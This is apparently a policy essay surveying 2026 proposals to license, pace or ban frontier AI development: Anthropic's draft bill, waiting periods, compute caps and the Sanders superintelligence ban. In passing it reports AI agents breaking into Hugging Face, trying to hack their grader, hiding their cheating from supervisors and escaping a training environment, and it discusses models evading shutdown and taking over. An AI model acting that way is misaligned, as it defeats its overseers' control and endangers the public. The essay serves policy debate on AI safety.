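Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, came to a similar conclusion, arguing on the day of OpenAI's announcement that the voluntary programme had become involuntary preapproval. The administration finished its "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare in October,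 noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether companies could also share their models with other governments.

The system does badly on nearly all of the six points a licensing law has to settle. The trigger is a secret benchmark, the standard is unpublished, and there is no known way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system the worst version of licensing because the government intervened arbitrarily, after Anthropic had already released the model.

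A secret system is also easy to abuse. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to hold up a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions from it, which might start with safety and later extend to what a model may say. Conner had earlier raised a similar worry in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, where he imagined officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. He thought the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's military contracts, so outsiders could not tell whether it was acting out of concern for safety or retaliating.

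The episode still supports licensing in one respect. It showed that a government can act quickly to control AI, despite the common claim that governments are too slow. The government took a leading model off the market within days and got another company to hold back its release by asking. The restrictions lasted 19 days for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI. However, the government lacked a lawful procedure that companies and the public could check.

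### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's experience in June may explain the bill it circulated in Congress that autumn. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. A spokesperson said it represented the proposals the company had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the draft was weaker than Amodei's essay in at least two ways.

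The essay called for private examiners whom the government "authorized and inspected". Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. The company they evaluated could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

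The essay also proposed giving the government the power to block a model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

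Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this would be difficult because the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

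Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. That choice is odd because Anthropic's chief executive complains that Congress moves too slowly for AI.

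One argument for putting a judge in charge of licensing is constitutional, since American courts are suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that film censors had to carry the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a court. Nobody knows yet whether a model's weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections. A court would also help protect developers from an administration that holds a grudge against them.

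But the FRONTIER Act also offers judicial review, though the model would have to stop before the company could contest the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay in use during the case unless the judge acted at once. That is a serious drawback, because the draft lets no one go to court until the danger is imminent.

Hashim credits the draft with good rules on company security and with covering automated AI research, which the FRONTIER Act handles less well. After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints, but he did not promise to drop the court petition.

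| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's June essay | A government agency, or private examiners it authorises | The government |
| Hassabis's plan | A standards body that the industry funds | The body, once market access depends on its tests |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a government licence | The commerce secretary, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
| Senate draft | Undecided | The government, subject to a court challenge |
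| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court |
| The system since June 2026 | National security agencies | The administration |

### Regulatory capture

The most damaging objection to licensing is that the largest companies would end up controlling it. David Sacks argues that the audits and risk assessments Amodei now wants are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted by VandeHei and Allen) and cannot work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. If tests and legal work cost $20 million, they add 0.2% to a $10 billion development budget but 20% to a $100 million one, so a rule that applies equally to every company can still protect the ones that asked for it.

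History gives this argument some support. From 1938 to 1978, American airlines needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states, and the board let in no new major airline in that time. This could happen without corruption, because the board's members dealt with the existing airlines every day, while potential competitors had no one to represent them.

The political scientist Dave Karpf distrusts the companies' influence for different reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), he argued that Amodei consistently asks for rules that help Anthropic, such as making every competitor adopt tests and audits it already uses. Karpf accepts that Amodei's worries are sincere but notes that they have not stopped him from preparing to sell shares to the public.

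Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works in the same office and does a similar job for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may not want to upset a future employer. If the company's funders match the salary instead, the evaluator depends on them. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

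Supporters of licensing can reply to Sacks that a law could exempt small companies. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million if a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, so most startups would never come near that threshold. The FRONTIER Act requires outside assessments only at a much higher level. Sacks has a better point about custom models, because the bill is unclear about how it treats a small firm that adapts someone else's frontier-scale model, but Congress could fix this with one sentence.

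However, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. As algorithms improve, more of the dangerous models will be small, and a law with broader exemptions to protect startups will miss more of them.

The airline example is also less discouraging than it first appears. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided whether the public needed another airline, which let existing airlines argue that it did not, whereas the FAA decides whether an aircraft is safe. A licensing law for AI should bar the authority from considering whether the market needs another model, and should set deadlines so that it cannot keep a newcomer waiting indefinitely.

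Even safety regulators can become too close to an industry. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing's own employees, partly because Boeing had the expertise. AI regulators would face the same temptation to delegate, with an even smaller pool of experts to draw on.

Karpf argues against letting the industry design and police its own rules, and his argument supports a strong public regulator. He points out that bank supervisors who work inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. The FRONTIER Act goes some way towards this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. They could also lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. But developers would still choose their verifiers, so a strict verifier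 might attract few customers. If the government assigned verifiers and paid them from a levy on the industry, they would not face this pressure to be lenient.

Regulatory capture can also happen without licensing. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* warns that even the voluntary system, with its classified benchmarks, could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage over developers. The big laboratories already have staff who meet the agencies and learn what they want. A startup would have a better chance under published rules that it could challenge in court.

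## The case for slowing development without stopping it

A licensing authority judges one model at a time, so companies could pass every review and still improve AI faster than anyone learns to control it. Supporters of pacing want to limit that speed so that safety research, security and oversight can keep up.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likens slowing development to flattening a curve. He thinks halting AI and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing lets a government speed up or slow down as conditions change. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Opponents can therefore accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that their measures might never deliver. The proposals became much more specific in the second half of 2026, but much of his complaint still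 applies.

### From an open letter to an outline for a law

The word "pacing" caught on in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. Fist and Khan later counted more than 1,300 signatures. The employees warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Because competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to back international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

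The employees asked only that slowing down be made possible, a much weaker request than the 2023 letter's. That probably helped to attract senior people who would not have signed a call for a pause, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Supporters disagreed about who should move first. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the tools voluntarily. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought that no individual actor was willing to stop alone.

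In September Amodei asked for the slowdown itself. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

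1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside examiners with roughly an employee's access, the means to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, partly because of antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

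The first step does not slow development by itself. Amodei puts it first because a promise to slow down means little if outsiders cannot check whether the company is keeping it.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely. (If Anthropic stopped believing that, he says, it would stop.) Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, quotes much of the outline in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). It has five principles:

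1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** A new model may not help to improve its successors until a waiting period has passed.
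5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government can block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Only the last two would directly slow development. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. This differs markedly from the draft bill Anthropic circulated in the autumn.

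OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want to limit how far superintelligence surpasses people. They say the limits should loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability.

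### How OpenAI and Amodei differ

OpenAI wants to measure progress with a single number, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ to the second, and so on through N tokens, then:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

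Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so better prediction is the best guide to progress. He published OpenAI's own prediction scores even though they help competitors see where the company stands. overfeed.news lists them in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A perfect predictor would score zero. The last column below converts each score into the probability that the model typically gave to the right token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms and counts by token.

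| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a compute threshold because better algorithms also lower perplexity, so they do not make the limit obsolete. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing development but considers it much better than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

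But the table also shows that this number would be an awkward basis for a law. The gap between GPT-4 and a model that does groundbreaking mathematics is 0.15, and the score doesn't indicate where danger begins. Reasoning at length before answering can make a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. If a low score triggered restrictions, developers would have a reason to make their models score badly, so outsiders would have to run the test on text that the companies had never seen.

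Altman and Brockman say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the threshold should lie, who would check or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads their memo as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is about right for now, since a limit cannot stop anyone until someone defines and enforces it.

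Amodei relies on assessments of each model instead of a common score. His tests and embedded evaluators would check whether a model behaves as intended, whether the company can monitor it, and whether thieves could steal it. These assessments are closer to what matters, but they depend much more on the assessors' judgment.

They also disagree about where to stop. Amodei wants to limit the speed of progress but names no final ceiling, so capabilities can keep rising if safety keeps up. Altman and Brockman think a ceiling could be necessary even if alignment succeeds. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reason, which is that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI's position is stricter on paper, but Amodei's outline would slow companies sooner in practice, because a waiting period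 can start before anybody has agreed on a maximum level of capability.

### What the extra time is for

The central argument for slowing development is that extra time helps only if researchers can use it, and now they can. In 2023, Amodei objected to a pause because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. That no longer applies. Today's models deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can observe these failures, look for their causes and test remedies. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment.

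The events of 2026 support the first half of this argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved in ways that nobody could have studied in GPT-4. They worked as a group, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

Lessons from today's models are less certain to apply to much more capable ones. A method might work well on a model whose reasoning people can follow but fail on one whose reasoning they can't. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because even with AI doing some of the research, nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If he is right, Amodei's year or two would not be enough to finish the work, but it could still be well worth having because a partial solution is better than none.

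The argument also leaves open when to slow down. If each generation of models teaches researchers more than the last, there will always be a reason to wait for the next one before doing so. A later generation may be too dangerous to study, and researchers could learn this too late.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) says that safe development needs progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back when necessary. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) Slowing development provides only the third. A company that slowed its training for a year but neglected the other two would delay its model without much reducing the risk.

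One economic model suggests that slowing capability research adds little safety if a laboratory can take computing power from customers instead, which somewhat weakens the case for pacing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by Li Gan of Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was smaller to begin with, without delaying capabilities. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

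So in this model nearly all of the benefit comes from doing more safety research rather than from slowing down. But Gan chose the 75% and 25% as starting points, and the regulator in the model may delay each capability only up to a deadline, which rules out a long slowdown. The remaining risks of 51% and 14% are also far higher than anyone should accept. We can conclude that a company can improve its safety considerably without waiting for a law on pacing, but not that pacing is useless.

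### Waiting periods

Under Amodei's fourth principle, a company that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The company's researchers would keep working with older models, and examiners would have time to find problems in the new one before the company used it to improve later models.

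With a waiting period, researchers can still use AI to do AI research, but the models they use stay a fixed time behind the frontier. Suppose the help AI gives them doubles every four months. They would then have about 92% of the help they would otherwise have with a 14-day wait, about 71% with a 60-day wait, and about 60% with a 90-day wait. Research would slow at every stage, and a delay to one model would also delay the next.

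The rule is fairly easy to check. An examiner needs to know when a model finished training and which models the researchers have used since. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is harder to apply. A company could make a series of small improvements, each too slight to trigger the waiting period, and end up with a much better model without ever having to wait. It could also keep adjusting a model and argue that training was not over. A law would have to count small improvements together and define when training ends.

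The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in August that companies should use only models at least nine months old for AI research. They argued that, apart from its effect on speed, a longer wait postpones the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

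### Caps on research computing

The second mechanism limits how much of its computing power a company may spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also of the AI Futures Project, describe how it could work:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours it used and details such as who ran it and on which model.
2. It sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else, and converts the hours on different chips into a common unit.
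3. It publishes the share that goes to each purpose, and an independent auditor verifies the figures.
4. It moves computing power out of capability research until that share is below the cap.

In the proposal's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research, 19% on serving customers and only 4% on other research, including safety. Capping capability research at 15% of computing power would make the company cut it by more than three-quarters. The company could sell much of the freed capacity to customers, so the cap would cost less than leaving chips idle. The cap covers all capability research, so a company could not do what OpenAI did in August, when it cut computing power for one group of models and moved most of that computing power to others.

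A percentage cap weakens as a company buys more chips. If its total computing power grew by 180% a year, 15% of the total would equal the original research budget after about 17 months. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests avoiding this with a fixed ceiling, such as 10% of the level at the end of 2026.

Deciding which jobs count as capability research would be harder than counting them. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition, and they published their proposal quickly, without much confidence in any one detail. They would count all work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. For example, a method that gets models to follow instructions more reliably does both. If the cap covers such work, pacing will discourage some of the safety research it is supposed to make time for, but if the cap exempts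 it, companies will describe much of their work as safety research.

The group's August proposal dealt with this differently. Companies would devote, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research, and they would have to publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions. A company is unlikely to hide a valuable discovery in research that its competitors can read. But publication could be dangerous if the safety research helps other developers build more capable models.

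### Thresholds and proof of safeguards

The third mechanism lets a company move past a level of capability only after it shows that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's second principle and Amodei's fifth both work this way. The company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Outside auditors look for weaknesses in it, and if they are not convinced, the company has to stop until it can answer their objections.

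A risk threshold is appealing because it delays a model only if its developer cannot show that it is safe, whereas a waiting period delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one. In August, Lifland and colleagues said that a limit on risk would be ideal if auditors could run it competently. Their example was a law limiting each company to a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. Even that would be very permissive, because a company that took the full 1% every month would run an 11% risk over a year.

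By November, however, Westover was arguing against safety cases as the way to slow AI now. One objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would rely on rough judgments, under heavy pressure to let the company continue, and might well approve dangerous models. Companies would then go on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Loose standards also make it easier for regulators to favour one company over another.

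Another objection is that thresholds slow companies too late. Westover compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may take longer to work than the driver expects. Thieves could also steal the methods for building a dangerous model before anyone has built it. Companies might run fewer risky tests and release fewer models to avoid producing evidence against themselves. Rivals also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is willing to accept the disadvantages.

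The AI Futures Project has good reasons to prefer waiting periods and computing caps for now. Both can begin before anyone agrees on how dangerous a model is, and both rely mainly on things an auditor can count. But they are blunt, because without some assessment of risk, nobody can say whether a wait should last two weeks or two years. Westover accepts this, and wants a science of risk assessment to develop while the simpler rules are in force.

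Some of these objections apply less to Amodei's proposal than to a system that only checks models before release. He wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as release, and he proposes a waiting period alongside the threshold. Lifland supports giving the government this power despite the problems with judging risk, because the alternative is to let companies weigh the dangers of their own work. The AI Futures Project's first choice, which is stricter than any of the three mechanisms, is to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

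### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delays to two milestones with a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the second is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the effect on a later milestone, superintelligence.

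| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The first two delays are medians from wide ranges of outcomes, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. He also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is generous because a real law would probably start later and have gaps. The 14-day figures depend on a company keeping the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

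The delays are short because researchers keep working with a model that is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he hopes for. That seems right for the waiting period he first proposes, although an agency could lengthen it. His fifth principle could also add delays that nobody can yet estimate.

Larsen and Dean expect considerably more from a 15% cap on research computing. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by a year. They think a year would most likely still be too little to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use that time to work toward a more durable agreement.

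All of these figures depend on a forecast that AI will soon take over AI research. After METR's study of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI would probably reach the first milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its results do not show that AI that excels at such research will quickly master everything else. Progress in other fields, it argues, may depend on data that companies can only collect in the outside world.

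In one variant of the model, *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a result has real value outside the experiment that produced it. That change alone moves the projected arrival of AI capable of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, a delay of 20 months, which is several times the delay from a 90-day wait. If progress is that slow, safety researchers will gain more time from the difficulty of improving AI than from Amodei's speed limit.

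A modest delay can be justified even if it leads to deaths. If advanced AI would prevent 5% of deaths, postponing it by four months would result in about a million more deaths. Lowering the risk of human extinction by slightly more than 0.01 percentage points would save as many lives in expectation. That is a very small reduction, but a company could fail to achieve it if it spent the four months doing what it would have done anyway.

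### What companies have done alone

Anthropic has gone furthest in public. It committed to embedded evaluators in September and has since started working with them. Its 14-day wait is a shorter version of the wait Amodei wants for everyone. In November it also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay is at least six weeks and that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance the frontier to safety projects. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

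The six weeks probably achieve less than the 14 days. Lifland's median estimate is that postponing the run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. The 100 employees may matter more than the later start date, because the estimate of delay doesn't include the benefit to Anthropic if they make real progress on alignment.

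OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a closed training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Some of its staff doubt that safeguards can keep up at the current speed. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment on the July statement that every couple of weeks new models would make misuse and misalignment significantly more dangerous.

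### Why companies do not simply slow down

The simplest objection to all these appeals is that a company can slow down on its own if it wants to. Amodei can postpone a training run without Congress, as he has just shown. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

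The companies reply that if one firm slows down alone, a less careful firm will overtake it and the world will get the same technology only slightly later. The AI Futures Project estimates that a company that kept a 14-day wait by itself would reach AI capable of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks after an otherwise equal competitor. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it would get there 3.5 to 5 months late and could easily lose the lead. So it is consistent for Anthropic to adopt the short wait now and ask for a law that imposes the long one on everybody.

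This reply is less convincing when the company asking for restraint is also setting the pace. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy encourages two races at once. Amodei hopes rivals will copy its safety practices, but they also have to match its models. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but maintains that a leading company has more power to pull the others towards safer practices. He concedes that a company in second place has some of this influence too.

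Fear of losing ground also doesn't explain why companies haven't taken steps that would hardly slow them. A laboratory could publish audited figures for how much of its computing power goes to capability research without giving up any chips. Competitors would learn something about its priorities, much as they did when OpenAI published its perplexity scores. But they could also see whether it was slowing down, and would have one less excuse for not doing the same.

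## The case for a moratorium or a ban

Slowing AI development helps only if safety research can catch up at the slower speed, and supporters of a halt doubt that it can. They think researchers are so far from knowing how to control superintelligence that companies should keep today's models and stop building much more capable ones. Some want a moratorium and others a ban, for much the same reasons.

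### The argument for stopping

The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe.
2. Learning how will probably take many years.
3. If someone builds an unsafe superintelligence, nobody will be able to undo it.
4. So nobody should build one until its developers have shown that it is safe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases the first step of its argument on how developers make models. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. Developers use an automated process to set hundreds of billions of numbers or more, instead of writing a model's behaviour line by line. Nobody understands those numbers well enough to explain a particular choice or to give the model a particular goal. Developers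 have not fully succeeded in stopping their models from cheating at tasks and lying to users. The attack on Hugging Face is newer, similar evidence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

Companies can reply that they find and reduce many such faults, and that most people use chatbots without coming to harm. Amodei thinks the risks can become "very small" with the right choices. But engineers usually repair a model after it has misbehaved, which would help little if a superintelligence's first serious failure left no chance to repair it. The first step therefore depends heavily on the third.

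Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of disaster would be enough to justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That share is alarming, though most of the researchers put the chance below 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make a stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

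The main objection to the second step is that AI could quickly do the safety research itself. OpenAI once had a team working on this, and Anthropic is still pursuing it. Scher and colleagues answer that the first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. AI's success in mathematics doesn't show that it can do safety research, because software can check a proof but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a new system is safe. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious, and that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. But they want governments to prepare for a longer pause because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

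Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the third step, since they expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to notice problems and build defences. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with engineered viruses, are cheap to carry out and extremely hard to defend against. Attackers may have the advantage for a while even if defenders eventually win. People's ability to undo a mistake also depends on where the model is running. A company can switch off a dangerous model on its own computers, but probably not one that has copied itself elsewhere and can evade the people looking for it.

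Nobody can reliably predict how capable a model has to be before this happens, so MIRI's researchers reject delaying a pause. Stopping early would also be easier to enforce, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one.

The fourth step needs a moral judgment, because stopping also does harm, and a long halt does far more than a year's delay. If advanced AI would prevent 5% of deaths, a 20-year halt would lead to about 62 million deaths, and it would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to offset them. If AI would prevent all deaths, the halt would lead to 1.24 billion, and the risk would have to fall by 15 points. Someone who expected AI to prevent all deaths, put the risk of extinction at 10% and counted only people alive today should therefore oppose a 20-year halt, even if it removed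 the risk entirely.

MIRI's plan would reduce the benefits lost to a halt by leaving current models in use and exempting specialised systems, such as those for medicine and self-driving cars. But the case for a decades-long halt still depends much more than the case for a short one on how much weight future generations are given, or on doubts that AI would soon save many lives.

### Who wants a halt

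The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 has the broadest support, with more than 134,000 signatures. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition that would end only with "broad scientific consensus" about safety and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Such different people could sign it partly because they did not have to agree on which models to stop or whether to impose the prohibition without China.

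Campaign groups have been more specific. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. MIRI has drafted a full treaty of its own. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies legislators for a ban on superintelligence, and in 2024 it proposed a plan to prevent anyone from building it for 20 years.

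Bengio, who in 2023 put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, is also working on an alternative through his non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. If it succeeds, developers might have a safer way to make very capable systems, so his support for a prohibition is compatible with wanting advanced AI.

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause first. Lifland argues that pausing AI research would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. He thinks the United States should then try very hard to negotiate a deal, and MIRI's draft treaty is one he would accept. If the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless, he would restart development as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead, and try to slow China down by other means. MIRI's researchers are less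 hopeful about a pause by one country, which they think might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

David Krueger, who now runs a group called Evitable, has also called for a halt. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), he argued that the voters who seemed to be objecting to data centres in November actually wanted a pause on AI itself. He thinks governments can stop AI if they target the chips.

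The newest supporter in Congress is Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan. On December 6, 2026, she called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centres and selling powerful chips to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She presents this as a matter of national security. She wants a joint committee of Congress on AI safety, modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Her plan also includes an oversight agency and an "AI Bill of Rights" (McNamara, 2026, *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*). As a moderate with a background in intelligence, she is a useful ally for a movement that had relied mostly on progressives and populists in American politics.

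### The Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, sets out the main terms:

1. **The ban.** Nobody may build or deploy artificial superintelligence. The term covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and also one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
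2. **The pause.** Work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, stops at once.
3. **The end of the pause.** Work can resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.
4. **Charters.** After that, any company that builds or sells advanced AI needs a charter from the department.

The ban is stricter than the Future of Life Institute's statement because it has no condition for ending. Even if every scientist in the field agreed that a particular superintelligence was safe, building it would be a crime until Congress changed the law.

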